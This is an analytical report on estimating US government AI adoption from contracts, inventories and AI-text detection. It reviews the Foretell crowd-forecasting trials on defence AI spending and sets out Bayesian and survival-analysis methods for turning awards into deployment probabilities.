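Supplier names are a poor way to match purchases with observed use because agencies often don't report them. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* examined the 445 uses that agencies call high-impact, mainly those in which AI is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Only 115, or 26 percent, have anything in the supplier field, and some of those entries contain phrases such as "Law Enforcement Sensitive" instead of a company name.

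GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) comes closest to matching purchases with observed use. GAO took possible civilian cases from the inventories and the news, asked officials which ones had contracts, and chose nine. It added four from the Defense Department. The 13 acquisitions involved 44 contracts and agreements, an average of more than three each, so a single contract for a product probably doesn't cover all the spending on it. One of the nine civilian uses was missing from the public inventory. Because GAO chose uses that had contracts, its sample cannot show how many uses have none.

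According to Brookings, more than 1,600 entries for 2025 state who developed the AI. Contractors took part in developing 72 percent of the deployed ones. Agencies built the other 28 percent alone, so even a perfect search for AI development contracts would miss them.

A keyword search probably misses much more. If the 72 percent figure applies to all 1,040 deployed uses, contractors helped with about 750 of them. Denford and colleagues found only 424 new civilian contracts that mentioned AI over two and a half years. The figures need not match, because one contract can support several uses and some contracts are older. Still, the gap makes it seem unlikely that most contracts for working AI mention it in their descriptions.

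The same data suggest that contracts may help predict deployment. Among deployed projects, 72 percent are contracted and 28 percent are in-house, while projects not yet deployed are split about evenly. Brookings considers two explanations possible. Projects with a contractor may be more likely to reach use, or agencies may have become better at building their own AI, so that newer projects, which are less advanced, rely less on contractors. Following the undeployed projects of 2025 through the next two inventories would help distinguish between these explanations, provided agencies kept the same identifier for each project. Many have not, and Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 entries between 2024 and 2025 by agency and name.

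To estimate the false-negative rate, a forecaster could draw 100 deployed uses at random, ask each agency how it got the software, and count the cases in which a public contract came first. This would take some weeks of letters and phone calls, but no new data system.

### AI-written text in government documents

Researchers can also observe use by looking for its results. For a pilot study published in July 2026, Atkinson and O'Bryan collected 3,068 public documents from four American and six Chinese government-related sources. They took up to 100 documents per source from each of 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026, stopping in late April 2026. They ran each document through Pangram, a commercial program that divides a text into passages, estimates whether AI wrote each one, and gives the share of the document that it attributes to AI.

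By 2026 the average share was 7 percent for the Chinese sources (plausible range 2 to 12 percent) and 5 percent for the American ones (1 to 11 percent). Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. The table gives the 2026 results for six of the ten.

| Source | Documents in 2026 | Average share flagged as AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
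| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| China's Ministry of Science and Technology | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
| US Federal Register, documents mentioning AI | 86 | No signal | |
| White House science office | 5 | No signal | |

Atkinson and O'Bryan observe that the Chinese signal is strongest in bodies that make or administer policy, while the American signal comes from publications further from policymaking. That contrast is based on few documents, and five releases from the White House science office are too few to show that its staff avoid AI. The sources also publish very different kinds of text.

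The study reports no error rate for Pangram's detector on the documents it examined. Its main check against false alarms is a 2021 sample of 864 documents, written before chatbots were widely available. The share flagged was near zero for every source, so false alarms on ordinary official prose seem rare, at least in the style of 2021. The sample doesn't show how much AI writing the detector misses, and chatbot drafts that staff rewrite may well escape detection. Independent tests rate Pangram as the strongest commercial detector, but few tests have measured its performance in Chinese. Pangram also partly funded the study.

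Atkinson and O'Bryan separately checked 200 documents to see whether their software had collected the real text. Seven had no real content, mostly because the web page was just a link to a file. They then searched the whole collection, found 29 such pages and recovered the text for 28. This makes the sample more trustworthy but doesn't test the detector.

Procurement records and inventories are evidence of stated adoption, meaning the models an office has licensed or the uses it acknowledges. AI-written text is evidence of what people actually did (revealed behaviour), whether or not their office bought anything. It can therefore be used to detect AI use at the Defense Department and other bodies that publish no inventory.

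However, it may not be government use in the sense a forecaster needs. *Military Review* publishes essays, largely by serving officers and defence researchers, and an officer may have polished one at home with a personal AI account. The method also cannot yet reliably identify the model, and it covers only writing, so it could not confirm that the Navy was using Saltmarsh's software or any other AI that analyses images. Its best use is probably the one Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest, which is to pick out offices to investigate through interviews or procurement records.

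### Uses with no purchase to find

A free trial is the simplest case of use without a recorded purchase. If Saltmarsh lets a Coast Guard station use its software for three months at no charge, the government obligates no money and the contract database has no record of the trial. The station may already depend on the software by the time a contract appears.

Suppliers also add AI to software that an agency already has. The General Services Administration (GSA) acquired a program for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. A search for AI contracts would probably miss that purchase. Microsoft's Copilot, which GovExec found in 102 inventory entries, is likely to cause the same problem because agencies can add it to Microsoft products they already license.

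Agencies sometimes get an AI model through a contract with a company other than its developer. The Defense Department used Claude through its contract with Palantir to help capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to *Wall Street Journal* reports that Brookings cites.

Nominal prices create a different problem, since the purchase may be on record but the amount is no guide to use. In August 2025 GSA reached government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots for $1 per agency for the first year, and Google charged less than 50 cents. If an agency gave 10,000 staff a chatbot on those terms, the same access at an ordinary price of, say, $20 per person per month would cost $2.4 million a year. A chart of AI spending would show almost nothing in the first year and a jump to $2.4 million on renewal at that price, even if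 the number of users stayed the same. Spending data from 2025 and 2026 will therefore understate the spread of chatbots at first and may exaggerate it afterwards.

Classified purchases are the largest gap in public procurement records for security uses of AI. The Defense Department has a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities, which GAO reviewed to choose its four military cases. Outsiders cannot compare that list with public contracts, so forecasters cannot count how many of the activities are missing from the public record. In-Q-Tel's unannounced investments present the same problem.

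Some everyday AI use may leave no evidence for auditors to find. Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that the National Archives has told agencies they need not keep records of AI that staff use for "personal convenience".

### Facial recognition in 2021

Agencies may not know what their staff use. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers, and 20 reported using facial recognition. Eight of the 20 owned a system, while the other 12 relied on systems owned by others, such as state police forces, other federal agencies or companies, according to FEDweek. A search for agencies that had bought a system would therefore have missed up to 60 percent of the users. The share missed is probably lower, because some of the 12 may have paid a company for access under a contract.

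All 14 agencies that used the technology in criminal investigations used systems from outside the federal government. Only one, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, had a way to track which outside systems its employees used. Another agency first told GAO that its staff did not use such systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. If GAO had accepted the first answer, its survey would have wrongly recorded no use, and so would any inventory based on the same official's knowledge.

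GAO recommended that 13 agencies start tracking the use of outside systems and assess the risks. A year later, it reported that three had begun tracking but had not yet assessed the risks. Progress has since been uneven, and GAO still lists its tracking recommendation to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives as only partly addressed. OMB's definition for the inventories covers AI that an agency uses as well as AI that it buys, so a borrowed system should now appear in them, but only if the official who fills in the form knows about it.

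### Licences with few users

The opposite error is to count a purchase as use when the software goes unused. Published data are rarely detailed enough to check for this. OMB's list of inventory fields includes the supplier, the data and the security approval, but not the number of users or how often they use the AI. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* goes beyond OMB's requirements by adding estimated licence counts for common commercial tools, but these still measure access rather than use.

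In April 2026, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, made a similar claim about access, saying that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If 2,000 of an agency's 10,000 licence holders open the chatbot in a normal week, the licence count overstates regular use fivefold, but if 9,000 do, the count is nearly right. The inventories contain nothing that would help a forecaster tell which case is more likely.

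Officials have disclosed how many users the Maven Smart System has, which is rare. The figure would be more useful if the Pentagon also stated how many of those users had used the system in the past month. For a chatbot, a forecaster should ask an agency for the number of weekly active users before the number of licences.

The inventories contain some evidence of how often agencies stop using AI systems. The 2025 inventory lists 314 retired uses, equal to about 15 percent of the 2,133 listed the year before, so roughly that share stopped within a year. Some of those had never got past development, and agencies may have dropped other uses without reporting them. The next inventory should contain more retirements for a reason unrelated to quality, because the administration has since ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. GovExec found 25 uses of Claude in the 2025 list, mostly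 at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services.

A contract can stay on record for years after an agency stops using what it bought. The Department of Veterans Affairs hired a company to develop AI that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers. The department ended the programme in January 2023, but a search for its AI contracts would still find the award.

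## Forecasting trials that used defence contract data

Forecasters who rely on procurement records often have to predict the records themselves, because the newest defence entries are published months late and next year's do not exist yet. The best-documented test of whether people can do this is Foretell, a crowd forecasting project that began in 2020 and later ran under two other names. Its forecasters were usually more accurate than a projection of past trends. However, they answered few questions about defence money, and they greatly overestimated how many products the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) would move to follow-on contracts. None of these questions tested whether spending leads to use.

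### From Foretell to the RAND archive

In crowd forecasting, many people each estimate how likely an event is, and the organisers combine their answers. CSET launched Foretell, a crowd forecasting project, in June 2020 (*Introducing Foretell*, 2020) and recruited mainly graduate students and professionals interested in technology and security. The approach had a good record on other subjects. From 2010 to 2014, a team led by psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers used a version of it to win every year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

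Foretell became part of a larger programme called INFER in January 2022. The University of Maryland and the software firm Cultivate Labs ran INFER with a grant from the charity Open Philanthropy (Russell, 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*). RAND, a research institute, took it over in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The programme has since closed. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 409 published questions, 298 of which were scored.

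### Trends instead of big questions

Policymakers tend to ask questions too broad to score, such as whether the United States and China are heading for a cold war. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explained how Foretell broke such questions down. The team first described several ways the world might look in 2025. It then listed signs that each was approaching and chose one or more measurable trends for each sign.

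Defence contracts for AI research were one of these trends. *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) treated rising defence investment in AI research as a sign of two worlds in which tension with China was high. Foretell therefore used contract data as a leading indicator of international tension and the fortunes of the AI industry, rather than of AI deployment.

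For each trend, the team projected past values forward with exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent values more weight. The method also produces a 95 percent interval, the range that should contain the true value 19 times in 20. Forecasters saw the past values and gave their own estimates. To compare trends measured in different units, the team calculated a "trend departure":

trend departure = (value − projected value) ÷ width of the 95 percent interval

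CSET illustrated this with trade between the United States and China in 2020. The projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd expected $510 billion, a departure of −0.8 interval widths from the projection, and the actual figure was $560 billion, a departure of −0.5. The projection was $75 billion too high, an error of 0.5 interval widths. The crowd's forecast was $50 billion too low, an error of 0.3, but the crowd had correctly predicted that trade would fall well below its trend.

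### AI research contracts in late 2020

For one question, 83 people made 109 forecasts of how much the Defense Department would spend on AI research contracts from 1 July to 31 December 2020, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020).

| Spending | Final crowd forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $200 million | 3% | |
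| $200 million to $300 million | 7% | |
| Over $300 million, up to $400 million | 22% | |
| Over $400 million, up to $500 million | 35% | Correct |
| More than $500 million | 33% | |

The crowd gave the correct answer a 35 percent chance, only slightly more than the next most popular answer. An equal split across the five options would have given it 20 percent. The crowd was more confident about the general level of spending, with a 68 percent chance that it would exceed $400 million.

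The forecast was also easier than it looks, because the question stayed open from 3 August to 7 December, when more than five of the six months had passed. Defence records are published after a 90-day delay, so contracts signed up to about 8 September, the first ten weeks of the 26, could already have been public when forecasting closed. Few forecasters can have made much use of them, though, because 83 people made only 109 forecasts, which means at least 57 of them forecast just once.

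The amount came from Bloomberg Government, which sorted contracts into markets, including one for AI and machine learning. Its analyst Chris Cornillie told Inside Defense (*New analysis finds Pentagon annual spending on AI contracts has grown*) that true AI spending was probably higher, because the data left out classified contracts and much of the work under consortium agreements. The question also excluded purchases of finished products, since it counted only contracts coded as research and development.

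### The crowd against the trend line

In March 2021, CSET compared the crowd's forecasts with the projections on the first 16 trend questions to resolve. Two versions of the analysis survive, and they differ on defence contracts.

| | Version on CSET's website | Version on the forecasting site |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's average error | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Projection's average error | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Questions on which the crowd did better | 8 | 9 |
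| Questions on which the projection did better | 3 | 2 |
| Ties | 5 | 5 |
| Defence AI contracts | Below the projection | Above the projection |

In the version on its website, CSET counted defence AI spending among the crowd's biggest misses, because forecasters had expected a rise and spending had apparently fallen short of the trend. In the other version, contracts were 0.4 above the projection and the crowd had expected 0.5, so the forecast was nearly right.

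Late contract records probably explain why the same forecast was a failure in March and a success once the records were complete. CSET published the analysis on 23 March 2021, before the 90-day delay had run out for the last contracts of December, and the contract question did not resolve until 26 April. If CSET had drawn its data in late January, nearly all contracts signed since the start of November would have been missing. If the incomplete data put contracts about 0.7 below the projection, correcting that one figure to 0.4 above would change both average errors by the published amounts and turn one of the crowd's three losses into a win.

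The corrected result still calls for some caution because the projection was a weak baseline. A value at the edge of the 95 percent interval has a trend departure of 0.5. At least five of the 16 trends exceeded that, when fewer than one would be expected to. The pandemic is the obvious reason. The largest departure was in the share of software jobs that allowed remote work, and anyone who had lived through 2020 could see that the old trend no longer applied.

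Much of the crowd's lead came from that question and two others, on visas for Chinese nationals and on news coverage of privacy and security. Without those three, the crowd's average error was about 0.25 and the projection's about 0.35, a gap less than half as large. People seem to help most after events that past data cannot reflect, such as a pandemic, a war or a new law. In a year without such events, asking a crowd might do little to improve a forecast of defence contracts.

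On the two questions about defence AI money, the crowd beat the projection on contracts and tied with it on grants, but its grants forecast was still poor. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021), the crowd's average estimate was $94.6 million and the actual figure was $41.3 million. Although the estimate was more than twice the actual figure, it scored an error of only 0.3, which implies that the projection's interval was roughly $180 million wide. Past grant spending had been so erratic that almost any forecast would have looked acceptable on this scale.

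### Losing the data

CSET recognised that forecasters might have seen data from the period they were forecasting. Where the risk seemed high, it checked the crowd's earlier forecasts and found no material difference. It also changed the design so that the next contract question, for July to December 2021, closed just before July began. The organisers planned to settle it with the data available on 1 April 2022, after the 90-day delay.

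That better test never produced a result. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2021) records that an administrator voided the question because the project had lost access to Bloomberg Government's data. The matching question on grants failed because the supplier had added old grants to its database after the question opened, which changed the past values that forecasters had been given.

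The trial contains only one completed forecast of defence AI contract spending, made partly after the fact, so it cannot show how accurate such forecasts usually are. The trial also shows that these forecasts depend heavily on their data source. A forecaster who builds an indicator on a private company's classification may find a year later that the series has changed or disappeared.

### The Pentagon and Silicon Valley

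CSET tried the method on a broader question in *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship* (Page and Aiken, 2021), which surveyed 17 people from government, industry and universities with a professional interest in the answer. They included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had worked at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Trae Stephens of Anduril. Ten expected the relationship to improve over five years, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse.

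*Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) reports forecasts about the relationship between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley. CSET interviewed stakeholders and identified two ways to judge the relationship: business between the two sides and the department's access to technical talent. It chose five trends to measure these, and 14 other trends and events to measure outside influences such as Chinese military action and employee protests. For each trend, the stakeholders chose one of several ranges, from far below its past course to far above it. A crowd of 382 people then forecast the same measures.

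| Measure | Stakeholders | Crowd, November 2021 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly defence contracts with Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, mid-2024 | $1.6 billion | $1.4 billion | Unknown; question voided |
| Share of defence research subcontracts going to Northern California, mid-2024 | 5.2% | 5.2% | Unknown |
| DIU transitions, 2023 | 14.8 | 19.6 | 10 |
| Share of highly cited American AI papers with defence grants, 2023 | 3.5% | 5.6% | 4.4% in 2021 |
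| Share of Carnegie Mellon computer science graduates joining firms with defence contracts, 2023 | 44.9% | 44.5% | Unknown |

Of the 19 measures in the exercise, contracts with the five technology companies had the strongest link to stakeholders' expectations about the relationship. Those who expected a better relationship tended to forecast larger contracts, at $1.9 billion a year compared with about $1.4 billion for the others, which was also the crowd's forecast. Page found three statistically significant differences of this kind, where about one would be expected by chance with 19 measures and only 17 people.

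The trial doesn't show which group was right, because this question also depended on Bloomberg Government. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual dollar amount of DoD contracts* (2021) gives a starting point of $878 million for the year to March 2021. The Pentagon later awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion to Google, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, according to RTTNews' *Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Awarded $9 Bln Worth Pentagon Cloud Deal*. This award doesn't prove the optimists right, because the $9 billion is a ceiling, the forecasts concerned obligations, and Oracle was not one of the five companies. A researcher could still find out which group was right by adding up the obligations in public records.

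The forecast for the share of AI papers with defence funding is also only partly testable. The crowd thought the share would level off near 5.6 percent, while the stakeholders expected it to keep falling. The 2021 figure of 4.4 percent, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of highly cited U.S. AI publications supported by* (2021), supports the stakeholders' forecast so far, but it is little guide to the 2023 figure.

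One of the outside influences was the annual revenue of the same five companies, which stakeholders expected to reach $2.5 trillion by mid-2024 and the crowd expected to reach $2.3 trillion. Revenue was $1.47 trillion in mid-2022, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, and*. To reach even the crowd's figure, revenue would have had to grow about 25 percent a year for two years, and it had risen only 4 percent in the previous six months.

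### What happened to the DIU forecasts

DIU publishes transition counts, so readers can check these forecasts without a data supplier. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the number of Defense Innovation Unit transitions change* (2021) gives the crowd's last estimates. The question closed in April 2022 and never received an official result. The table shows the range that the crowd thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer.

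| Year | Crowd's estimate | Crowd's range | Actual transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14.0 | 7.1 to 25.9 | 8 |
| 2022 | 15.1 | 8.6 to 24.0 | 17 |
| 2023 | 17.7 | 9.9 to 27.3 | 10 |
| 2024 | 20.3 | 10.6 to 31.1 | 13 |

C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit highlights 2021 technology transition efforts* (2022) gives the count for 2021, and Edwards's *Defense Innovation Unit Transitioned 10 Commercial Prototypes to DOD Users* (2024) gives the count for 2023. Defense Daily reported that the 2022 count was DIU's highest until then, and Beck gave the 2024 count in his testimony.

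All four results fell inside the crowd's ranges, so its forecasters had a fair sense of how uncertain they were. Their central estimates were too high in three of the four years and totalled 67 transitions, when there were actually 48. Predicting 11 transitions every year, the number DIU recorded in 2020, would have been wrong by three on average, while the crowd was wrong by almost six.

The stakeholders' estimate of 14.8 for 2023 was almost exactly the trend projection, so here the projection beat the crowd as well. Transitions depend on what DIU started years earlier and on whether a military buyer has money that year, so the count varies from year to year. The crowd may have assumed that a young, growing organisation with strong political support would keep speeding up. The question also described transitions as leading to "large-volume procurement", a stricter test than DIU's own count,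 so forecasters who took the wording literally should have expected fewer transitions.

Four results from a single series don't outweigh the crowd's better record on the first 16 trends. But for annual counts this small, last year's figure or a simple average seems a safer starting point than a crowd's sense of momentum.

### Spending forecasts and actual use

Of these measures, DIU transitions came closest to deployment, but a transition requires only a follow-on contract. The others counted research money, sales, papers or people. Even if Foretell had forecast every defence measure perfectly, it would not have shown that any soldier or analyst would use the technology. No one, including INFER and RAND, appears to have published a later trial testing whether spending forecasts predict use.

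Page suggested extending the method to conditional forecasts, in which people estimate an outcome both with and without a given policy. A similar comparison could test whether procurement records improve forecasts. Organisers could choose 50 AI products and ask two groups of forecasters whether government staff would be using each one regularly in three years. Both groups would see the companies' public histories, but only one would see the contract records. If that group's forecasts proved more accurate, the records would have added information. Civilian agencies' AI inventories could supply many of the outcomes, but for military products the organisers would need officials to agree, before the forecasting began, to confirm use.

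## Turning an award into a probability of deployment

To turn an award into a probability, a forecaster starts with the share of comparable past awards that led to use, then adjusts it as later signals appear. For most programmes, nobody knows how often a given signal appears for technologies that never reach users, and different guesses about that number can move a forecast from 13 to 57 percent. With some judgement added, this method gives about a 22 percent chance of regular use by the end of 2029 for an imaginary cyber-defence tool with a new prototype agreement, and about 54 percent for the Air Force's new combat drones.

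### Six steps

Suppose the Navy has just signed a prototype agreement with Saltmarsh for its boat-detection software.

1. Define the capability, the user, the threshold of use and the date. "The Navy will adopt Saltmarsh" is too vague to score. "At least 30 Navy analysts will use Saltmarsh's boat detector every week for three months, starting before 31 December 2029" is precise enough. The forecaster should also decide in advance what evidence will settle the question.
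2. Choose comparable past awards before checking how they turned out. Otherwise the famous successes will creep in.
3. Set a base rate, the share of those awards that led to the outcome.
4. Update the base rate when a later signal appears, or fails to appear when it should have.
5. Allow for lead time. A product with a 40 percent chance of eventual use may have only a 15 percent chance within two years.
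6. Write down the forecast, the date and the reasons, and score it when the deadline passes.

The third step is harder than it looks because the records show contracts, not use. Henandez-Rivera (2023) pointed out in *Transition Analysis of Innovative Technologies into Military Applications* that nobody measured whether the military later used the technology from Air Force small-business projects that had secured long-term funding. A forecaster therefore also has to estimate the chance of use after a production award and the chance of use without one.

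For Saltmarsh, DIU's record suggests about a 25 percent chance of a production award. If 70 percent of products with an award come into regular use, and 5 percent of those without one do, the chance of use is:

(0.25 × 0.70) + (0.75 × 0.05) = 0.21, or 21 percent

The 70 and the 5 are guesses. The second figure can't be zero, because some DIU prototypes have supported real operations without a production award.

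### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the signal appears in the two groups:

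likelihood ratio = share of deployed technologies with the signal ÷ share of other technologies with the signal

In a hypothetical case, a forecaster gives a technology a 10 percent chance of deployment, then sees a signal found in 60 percent of technologies that governments later deploy and 15 percent of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 15 = 4, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 13, or about 31 percent.

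The same calculation can be done with counts. Of 1,000 technologies, 100 reach users, and 60 of those show the signal. Of the 900 that don't reach users, 135 show it. So 195 technologies show the signal, and 60 of them, or 31 percent, reach users. The other 135 are false positives. They make up 69 percent of the technologies that show the signal but only 15 percent of those that don't reach users, and the two percentages are easy to confuse. Bayes' rule uses the 15 percent, which is the false-alarm rate.

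A missing signal is also evidence. Of the 805 technologies without the signal, 40 reach users, so the probability of deployment falls from 10 to 5 percent.

### When nobody knows the false-alarm rate

The table keeps the 10 percent starting point and the 60 percent, and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| Share of failed technologies with the signal | Likelihood ratio | Probability if the signal appears | Probability if it does not |
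|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 57% | 4% |
| 10% | 6 | 40% | 5% |
| 15% | 4 | 31% | 5% |
| 30% | 2 | 18% | 6% |
| 45% | 1.3 | 13% | 7% |
| 60% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, an award does not help predict deployment because it is as common among technologies that failed as among those that succeeded. A forecaster who knows that 60 percent of deployed technologies once had a government award therefore also needs to know what share of failed technologies had one.

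That count needs a list of failed technologies, including those that never won an award, and hardly any programme publishes one. The outcome data are also unreliable. GAO found production contracts that were not tracked, so a researcher will record some successes as failures. In the example, if 20 of the 60 successes with a signal were recorded as failures, the measured likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to about 3.

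A forecaster who is unsure of the false-alarm rate should average the plausible rates first and then apply Bayes' rule once. If 5, 15 and 40 percent seem equally likely, the average is 20 percent, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the forecast is 25 percent. Averaging the three separate forecasts instead gives 34 percent, which is too high because seeing the signal makes the higher false-alarm rates more likely, and a simple average still weights all three rates equally.

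A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the base rate comes from companies with DIU agreements, it already includes the effect of having an agreement, so the forecaster should not raise it again for that reason. Likewise, a press release and the contract record that follows it are one piece of evidence.

### One signal with a measured ratio

DIU's early projects are a rare case where someone counted both groups. Schoemaker (2020), in *Analysis of the Factors that Correlate with Transition Outcomes*, an Air Force master's thesis, used DIU's internal files on 58 completed projects. The best predictor of a follow-on contract was whether the government added money to the prototype after signing the first agreement.

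| | Follow-on contract | No follow-on contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government added money | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No added money | 3 | 35 | 38 |
| Total | 19 | 39 | 58 |

Added money appeared in 84 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, a likelihood ratio of about 8. For a project with a 25 percent chance of a follow-on contract, added money would raise the forecast to 73 percent. The sample is small, however, so the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 21, and the new forecast anywhere from about 52 to 88 percent.

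If a project ends with no added money, the ratio is about 0.18, and the same 25 percent probability falls to about 6 percent. A lack of added money is much weaker evidence in a project's first months, when few partners have had a reason to add any.

The extra money may have come from partners who had already decided to buy, but a forecaster can still use it as a sign of that decision. The timing of the money matters more, because even an accurate signal is almost useless if it comes two weeks before the follow-on contract. The counts do not show how long before the contract the money arrived.

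Schoemaker also found that only 15 percent of the failures were due to the technology's performance. If the prototype worked in the other 85 percent and in every successful project, the likelihood ratio for a working prototype is only about 1.2. News of a successful demonstration would then move a forecast from 33 to 36 percent. Press releases about defence technology mostly report successful demonstrations, so forecasters who follow the field through them are relying on one of the weaker signals.

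Supplier type, military partner and technology field, including AI, were not statistically significant predictors of transition. With 58 projects, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference, but the results don't justify starting an AI forecast from a separate base rate.

### Awards that are still waiting

Schoemaker left out 62 projects that were still running. The 19 transitions are 33 percent of the 58 completed projects but only 16 percent of all 120. As with DIU's published rates, neither figure is quite the probability that a new project will transition.

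Survival analysis handles such right-censored cases by counting each award for as long as it has been observed. Medical researchers developed it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. Here the event is a production award instead of a death.

In an imaginary set of ten prototype agreements, three led to production awards, after one, two and three years. Of the seven that have not, three are 18 months old, one is 30 months old and three are five years old. The most common technique, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts at each production award how many agreements had lasted that long without one.

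| Years since signing | Agreements still in the count | Production awards | Share still waiting afterwards | Chance of an award by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 90% × 5/6 = 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 75% × 3/4 = 56% | 44% |

Only six agreements remain at two years, because one has already succeeded and three are too young to count. Simple division gives a success rate of three in ten, while the survival estimate of success within three years is 44 percent. That estimate is very rough because there are so few cases, and its plausible range is about 16 to 86 percent.

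The table also shows how a forecast should change while a company waits. A new agreement has a 44 percent chance of a production award within three years. An agreement that has just passed two years without an award has only a 25 percent chance of receiving one at the three-year mark.

The method assumes that young agreements will behave like old ones, which may not hold if a programme changes its rules or the technology changes quickly. Cancelled projects can no longer lead to deployment, so a forecaster should keep them in the count as failures instead of dropping them. If one of the three agreements that left the count at 18 months was in fact an older project that the Navy had cancelled at that age, the three-year estimate falls from 44 to 38 percent.

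DIU publishes yearly totals but not the signing and transition dates of every agreement, so a researcher would have to reconstruct those dates from contract records. The same method could estimate the time to actual use if agencies recorded when use began.

### Ranking the signals

Signals that appear closer to the time of use tend to be more reliable but give less warning. Schoemaker's results are a small example. He fitted one statistical model to what DIU knew when it signed an agreement, another to what it learned during the project and a third to what it knew at the end. A score for how much each model improved on a constant forecast rose from 12.6 percent for the first model to 20.4 percent for the second and 28 percent for the third.

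The table ranks six signals by how confident an outsider can be that use will follow, with 1 the most certain.

| Signal | Certainty | Typical warning | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and maintenance orders | 1 | Weeks to months | Judgement |
| Operating funds, such as yearly licences or fuel | 2 | Up to a year | Judgement |
| Program of record | 3 | Years for hardware, often none for software | Judgement, from a few cases |
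| Production award | 4 | Months for software, years for hardware | Judgement, from a few cases |
| Prototype agreement | 5 | One to four years | Partly measured: 20 to 30 percent lead to a production award |
| Equity stake | 6 | Up to several years, sometimes none | Judgement |

No row has a measured rate of operational use. Outsiders can calculate a rate only for the prototype agreement, and it measures how often these agreements lead to further contracts. Rankings also hide differences within a row. For instance, Howell and colleagues found that, among small research awards, only those on open topics raised a new firm's chance of a later defence contract.

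The equity stake ranks last because the public announcement usually omits the agency and the task, and because outsiders can't confirm In-Q-Tel's report that about half of its investments lead to adoption. If they could, a stake would rank above a prototype agreement.

Production awards can be very misleading signs of deployment, even though the Defense Innovation Unit says investors see them as the true measure of whether the department is serious. The Army's augmented-reality headset programme had a very large production award, yet GAO (2026) reported that it had not delivered an operational capability after three acquisition efforts.

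Training and maintenance orders rank first because they require staff time as well as money. A command is unlikely to take 200 people off their jobs for a week to learn software it does not intend to use. But a large test also requires training, and many of these orders are part of bigger contracts where outsiders can't find them.

### A defensive cyber tool

Tidewall is an imaginary AI tool that sorts security alerts for US Cyber Command. DIU signed a prototype agreement with its maker on 1 September 2026, and the record became public around 30 November. The question is whether at least 50 of the command's analysts will use Tidewall every week for three months, starting by 31 December 2029.

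The closest comparison is DIU's cyber-threat data project, in which Cyber Command bought from three of the four companies. GAO reported that DIU signed the agreements in 2021 and that the three companies had received production awards by September 2024. DIU classified the project as cyber, not AI, and because all four agreements involved the same buyer, they are closer to one case than to four independent ones.

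One way to combine this project with DIU's overall record is to treat the 25 percent as three successes in 12 imaginary cases and add the three successes in four real ones. That makes six successes in 16 cases, or a 38 percent chance of an eventual production award. The choice of 12 is a judgement about how much weight the overall record deserves. With 100 imaginary cases, the estimate would be 27 percent.

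Next comes lead time. The deadline is 40 months after signing, and the earlier project took somewhere between 33 and 45 months to produce its three awards. If 70 percent of the awards that ever come arrive early enough, Tidewall has about a 26 percent chance of a production award in time. Using the same guesses about use as for Saltmarsh:

(0.26 × 0.70) + (0.74 × 0.05) = 0.22, or 22 percent

If Cyber Command adds money to the prototype in 2027, the forecast of use would rise to about 43 percent with Schoemaker's ratio of 8, or about 35 percent with a ratio of 3, the low end of his range. This forecast rises less than the forecast of a contract because Tidewall would still have to meet the deadline and win over the analysts. If the prototype ends with no added money, the forecast of use falls to about 9 percent.

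The probability that Cyber Command will be using some AI tool to sort alerts should be much higher, because the command could buy from another firm or switch on a feature in software it already licenses. It is perhaps 85 percent, though that estimate rests on judgement alone.

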